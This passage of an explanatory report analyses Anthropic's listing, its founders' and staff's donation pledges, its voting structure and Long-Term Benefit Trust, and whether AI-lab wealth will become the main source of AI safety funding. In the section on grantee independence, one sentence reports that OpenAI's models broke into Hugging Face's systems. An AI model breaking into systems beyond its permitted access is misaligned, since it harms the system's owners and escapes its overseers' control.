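| $95 (TechCrunch's assumption) | $80 billion | $76 billion | $128 billion |
| $124.50 (possible first increase in the fund) | $105 billion | $100 billion | $168 billion |

The total is about $249 billion at the offer price, and it rises or falls by about $3 billion with each $1 change in the share price. TechCrunch's widely quoted figure of $156 billion is lower because it leaves out the founders.

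Charities could not collect even $249 billion quickly. The promised shares number about 3 billion, more than two and a half times as many as Anthropic sold in its record offering. Selling them all within a few months would probably push the price down.

For now, lock-ups prevent most such sales by barring insiders from selling or transferring their shares for a period after a listing. Most holders, including many employees, must wait up to 180 days from 18 November, until mid-May 2027, though the restriction could end sooner after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. The founders must wait up to a year, or until shortly after the third-quarter results if that is earlier, but they can release some of their shares around the 180-day mark.

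### Who controls Anthropic

Very little of this giving comes with power over the company. The Public Benefit Fund holds Class N shares, which Anthropic also uses to match staff donations. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation's shares of the same name, these carry no votes except where the law requires them. If a charity sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert into ordinary Class A shares, which carry votes.

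Class A shares carry one vote each but are capped at a combined 49.9% of the vote on general matters. A single Class F share has the other 50.1%. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that share belongs to an LLC formed by the seven founders and carries no right to profits. Issuing new stock does not dilute the Class F share's voting power.

A founder can remain a member of this LLC by keeping 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing. For someone with 240 million shares, that is 4.8 million, worth about $400 million at the offer price. A founder who gives away 80% still has ten times the minimum. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds that if most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The Class F share disappears if the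 LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

This arrangement makes the founders' pledge easier to keep, but it also means that donating the pledged shares will not reduce their control of the company. Even if one charity received all of those shares and became one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, it would lose any general vote in which the founders opposed it.

The main check on the founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects and can remove a majority of Anthropic's directors through a single Class T share. The trustees own no Anthropic stock, are paid only for their time, and choose their own successors in consultation with the company. In explaining why it created the trust, Anthropic pointed out that shareholders can normally elect, remove and sue directors, which pushes directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. The trust takes most board seats out of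 shareholders' control, and the founders' LLC has the deciding vote on the rest.

Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the trust is much of a check. He concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, because they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The employees' votes presumably come from Class E shares, which have no financial value and vote only on certain matters. Fortune reported in June that, before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the trust's arrangement with the company. Fried and Reiter, who worry about directors nobody can dismiss, counted that as a reason to prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's. For anyone who wants the trust to restrain the company, the power to override it is a weakness, whether investors hold that power or founders and employees do.

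Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. The current trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. When Bernanke joined in June, Anthropic said it wants trustees with expertise from many fields, and that they advise its leaders on critical decisions, especially those involving AI's risks. But the prospectus lists AI safety among the kinds of expertise the trust should have, and none of the four built a career in it. The fifth seat is empty and could easily go to someone who did.

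The trust is more independent than the OpenAI Foundation but has fewer powers. Its trustees gain nothing from a higher share price, while the Foundation holds a stake in OpenAI worth well over $100 billion. But the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. Anthropic describes its trustees as advisers on such decisions, so to stop a release they would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

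## Whether money from AI labs will become the main funding for AI safety

Very little of the wealth in OpenAI and Anthropic shares has reached AI safety groups so far. These groups still get most of their philanthropic money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, owe their fortune to Facebook.

The best public tally of AI safety funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, an online grantmaking platform, updated on 1 November. Its figures add up to about $566 million for 2025, 72% of it from Coefficient, and about $1.85 billion for 2026, 54% of it from Coefficient.

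| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 2025: its AI fund and a broader catastrophic-risk fund. 2026: all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | An estimate that includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Mostly money it advises other donors to give. The 2026 figure is a target |
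| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly risks from AI |
| Nine smaller funders | $62 million | $338 million | Varies. Two have no figure for 2025 |

These totals are rough and count some money twice, for example when Coefficient funds a group that makes its own grants. Counting only Coefficient's AI fund, which gave $324 million in 2025, and not its broader fund lowers Coefficient's share that year to 67%. The 2026 total probably overstates AI safety funding, because Coefficient's $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks.

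### What the labs' wealth has paid for

The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, according to its tax filing. The Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes $40.5 million of this as unrestricted grants to 208 community groups. None of the money was for an AI safety program, so Manifund lists the Foundation's AI safety giving that year as zero.

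The Foundation has promised much more. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and "AI resilience", its term for helping society cope with AI's risks, but Newsday noted that it gave no time frame. In March 2026, Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* said the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across all its programs. At $1 billion a year, spending the $25 billion would take at least 25 years.

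By December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants, more than three months early, but had paid out only several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the tax filing. In late September, the trade publication Inside Philanthropy had put approvals at more than $750 million and payments at nearly $200 million. A gap like this is normal when a foundation pays large grants in installments, but it means that approvals overstate how quickly the Foundation is paying out money.

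The Foundation's main announcements cover less than half of the $1 billion. Health has received the most, with $100 million announced in April and more than $125 million for scientific datasets announced in September (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). In June the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million for AI resilience. Community groups got $9.5 million from the first People-First AI Fund and $50 million from the second, which was split among 163 nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The rest presumably includes grants from the Foundation's jobs program.

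AI resilience is also much broader than AI safety. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* divides it into biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's impact on young people. If each area got an equal part of the $130 million, model safety would receive about $33 million, a tenth of what Coefficient's AI fund gave in 2025.

Not For Private Gain criticizes the OpenAI Foundation for spending too slowly. It points out that $1 billion is less than 1% of the Foundation's assets, whereas a private foundation would have to spend 5% a year, or roughly $10 billion. The 5% rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it isn't legally a private foundation, and the Foundation can't easily sell shares before OpenAI goes public. But Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If the Foundation's directors agree with him, spending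 the money over decades makes little sense.

Anthropic's charitable gifts have also gone mostly to other causes. Canelakes lists $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, and $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. Anthropic's donation to Public First Action is closer to AI safety, but it funds political advocacy.

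### How much Anthropic's staff could give

Most of Anthropic's staff can't yet donate their shares, so any forecast depends on assumptions. If employees kept all their pledges, Anthropic matched them in full and the shares stayed at $95, the pledges and matches would together be worth $76 billion. If donors spent 5% of that each year, they would give away $3.8 billion. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would get $380 million a year, which is two-thirds of its 2025 funding or about a fifth of its 2026 total.

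The share that goes to AI safety could be much higher or lower than a tenth. Coefficient Giving gave about 40% of its money to AI and other catastrophic risks in 2025, based on the total of just over $1 billion in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). By contrast, model safety would get about 3% of the OpenAI Foundation's money if it received a quarter of the $130 million for AI resilience.

| Share going to AI safety | Donors spend 2% a year | 5% a year | 15% a year |
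|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $46 million | $114 million | $342 million |
| 10% | $152 million | $380 million | $1.1 billion |
| 40% | $608 million | $1.5 billion | $4.6 billion |

To become the main source of funding, lab wealth would have to provide more than everyone else combined. Excluding the OpenAI Foundation, the 2026 total is about $1.6 billion. If the Foundation kept giving $250 million a year, Anthropic's donors would need to add about $1.35 billion. Employees could do that by spending 5% a year and giving 36% of it to AI safety, or by spending 18% a year and giving 10% of it to AI safety.

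At $95 a share, the founders' pledges are worth $128 billion. If 5% were given away each year and one-tenth of that went to AI safety, the same assumptions as above, they would add $640 million a year. That would bring the total from lab money to about $1.27 billion a year, or 44% of the field's funding if other donors stayed at their 2026 level. Very little of this could arrive before the lock-ups start to end in 2027.

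*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic both go public. A tenth of that would be more than twice AI safety's 2026 funding. But the OpenAI Foundation's stake and all of Anthropic's promised shares are together worth roughly $530 billion, so spending 5% a year would provide only about $27 billion. To reach $40 billion, donors would have to spend about 7.5% a year, or other people with AI wealth would have to give too.

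### How this compares with the companies' spending

Even $4 billion a year would be small compared with what AI companies spend. Google and Meta alone planned to spend as much as $140 billion on AI in 2025, about 250 times that year's philanthropic funding for AI safety, and they presumably spend more now. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, according to a headline carried by EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). At that rate, about two weeks of OpenAI's revenue equals all philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2026.

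The companies also pay for safety research themselves. Zaremba says they are investing "substantial resources" in it, so if in-house work counts, they may already be the field's largest funders. They have given much less to outside researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million in 2023, and Manifund reports that the fund now appears to be winding down.

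Donors can't match AI companies' budgets for computing power. Donors' money matters most for work that a company has little reason to fund, such as investigating its own accidents or campaigning for laws it opposes.

### Which causes the donors will choose

People who expect a large increase in AI safety funding point to the beliefs of Anthropic's staff. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of them, including founders, have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. AI safety is one of the movement's main causes. Michael Moody, a professor of philanthropic studies at Indiana University, said the planned giving "might be one of the biggest stories in corporate philanthropy ever".

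But global health is another of effective altruism's main causes. Coefficient, which has roots in the movement, allocated $1 billion in 2026 to the recommendations of GiveWell, a charity evaluator focused on global health, as much as it allocated to all catastrophic risks. Anthropic employees who share Coefficient's priorities might therefore give AI safety much less than half of their donations.

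Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is less likely to help fund AI safety. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to keep much of its safety research in-house, while the fund makes other kinds of giving possible. The fund could still pay for outside safety work, but there is little reason to include that money in a forecast.

The field has also had few large new donors. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had long been in the field. A German technology investor, Jan Beckers, has since committed €50 million over three to seven years, but his fortune didn't come from an AI lab.

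Pledged money can also arrive late or never. Anthropic's founders can revoke their pledges, and employees can leave money in donor-advised funds for years. In 2022, many people reportedly left jobs to start AI safety projects because FTX's founder had promised large grants, and then the company collapsed. Anthropic is a very different business, but a charity that hires staff in expectation of a promised gift of shares takes a similar kind of risk.

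Money from AI labs will probably become one of the two largest sources of AI safety funding within a few years, because the OpenAI Foundation is on course to be the second-largest funder in 2026, after Coefficient. Whether lab money provides most of the funding depends mainly on how quickly Anthropic's staff and founders give, and on how much they care about AI safety compared with global health.

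### Whether the field can use the money

A shortage of people who can judge grants could also slow the spending. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. In late 2025 Coefficient had three grant investigators on its technical safety team, which gave more than $140 million that year.

That team's record suggests the field could use more money if it had more grantmakers. Coefficient tripled the team's headcount in about a year and increased its grants from $40 million to over $140 million. Hazell said the impact per dollar stayed about the same. Coefficient has an interest in believing this, and the impact of research is hard to measure so soon. But if good projects had been scarce, the team should have struggled to find enough.

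Smaller funders have seen high demand too. A grant round on grantmaking.ai, a site run by Manifund, received 581 applications for a total of $1 million in funding. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in grants in its main 2026 round, after expecting to recommend $14 million to $28 million. The organization that runs the round admitted that its process caused confusion and delays, which shows how hard it is to expand quickly.

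It is still unclear whether the field could absorb several billion dollars a year. To do so, it would need many more large organizations, since a thousand grants of $100,000 come to only $100 million. Coefficient is trying to create such organizations through Project Tailwind, which offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million. In July it also announced a $160 million grant to an organization called Resolution.

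The OpenAI Foundation has a bigger staffing problem. By November, it had publicly named only three people on its AI resilience team and was still looking for a program officer for model safety. Hiring experienced people from other funders would help the Foundation but wouldn't add to the total number of grantmakers. Michael Belinsky, for example, led the AI safety program at Schmidt Sciences until he left in July to join the Foundation.

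### Whether grantees will stay independent

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups, to investigate. Redwood has a Coefficient grant of more than $70 million over two years, so it doesn't depend on OpenAI for money. Stan worries that this kind of independence won't last, because independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

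If governments paused AI development and Anthropic's shares fell by half, the forecast $380 million a year would fall to $190 million. A charity that relied on this money would therefore have a conflict of interest, because campaigning for a pause could reduce its own budget. Its director might avoid the subject even if no donor made threats.

Lab money could also shift the field's priorities without silencing anyone. Some critics expect Anthropic's donors to favor technical research over campaigns to restrict AI, partly because many of those donors do technical work. Charity law adds to this effect, because anyone at Anthropic who wanted to support candidates who favor strict regulation would have to use money outside their donor-advised fund.

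One reply is that Anthropic's donors are numerous and varied, so a charity that offends one can ask another. This protects charities better than relying on a single foundation, but these donors have the same employer and own the same stock. A proposal to shut down Anthropic's research would probably divide them more than a disagreement about grant strategy.

Donors could also sell their shares early. Once a donor-advised fund has sold its Anthropic stock, a fall in the price no longer reduces its grants. This is the simplest solution, but donors can't sell during the lock-ups, and those who expect the price to rise may prefer to wait. Donors would also still own any shares they hadn't pledged.

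By default, Coefficient and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, give the Against Malaria Foundation their equity in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They do this so that Coefficient has no financial interest in the companies its policy grants could affect. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Anthropic's donors could likewise give their shares to health charities and fund AI safety from other wealth, but few of them are likely to have much other wealth.

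A third option is to let independent people choose the grants. Lightcone Commons expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Its evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of halting the development of superintelligent AI. They can recommend groups that a lab employee might never consider, but the donors still make the final decision.

Some funders, such as the Astralis Foundation, take no money from major AI companies or their employees. Astralis plans to mobilize about $100 million in 2026. That is only about 5% of the field's total, but it could support some critics of the labs if other donors dropped them.

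There is already some evidence that a donor with a financial interest in a lab will fund work that could hurt it. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, is contributing $34 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. His priorities include speed limits on AI development, stronger liability laws and off-switches. But Tallinn was worried about AI long before he invested in Anthropic, so he may not be typical of its new millionaires.

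Funders sometimes punish speech. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation over the recipient's public statements, which it called "objectionable" and contrary to its values. The organization that runs its grant rounds also says it doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. That policy could discourage harsh criticism of a lab, though neither case shows that a funder was protecting one.

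The OpenAI Foundation raises the most serious concern about independence, because one board controls all its grants and most of that board's members are also directors of OpenAI. The Foundation says it wants to support independent testing of AI models, which could include OpenAI's. But as of 1 November it had not published a list of its AI resilience grants, so outsiders couldn't check whether any of the money had gone to OpenAI's critics.
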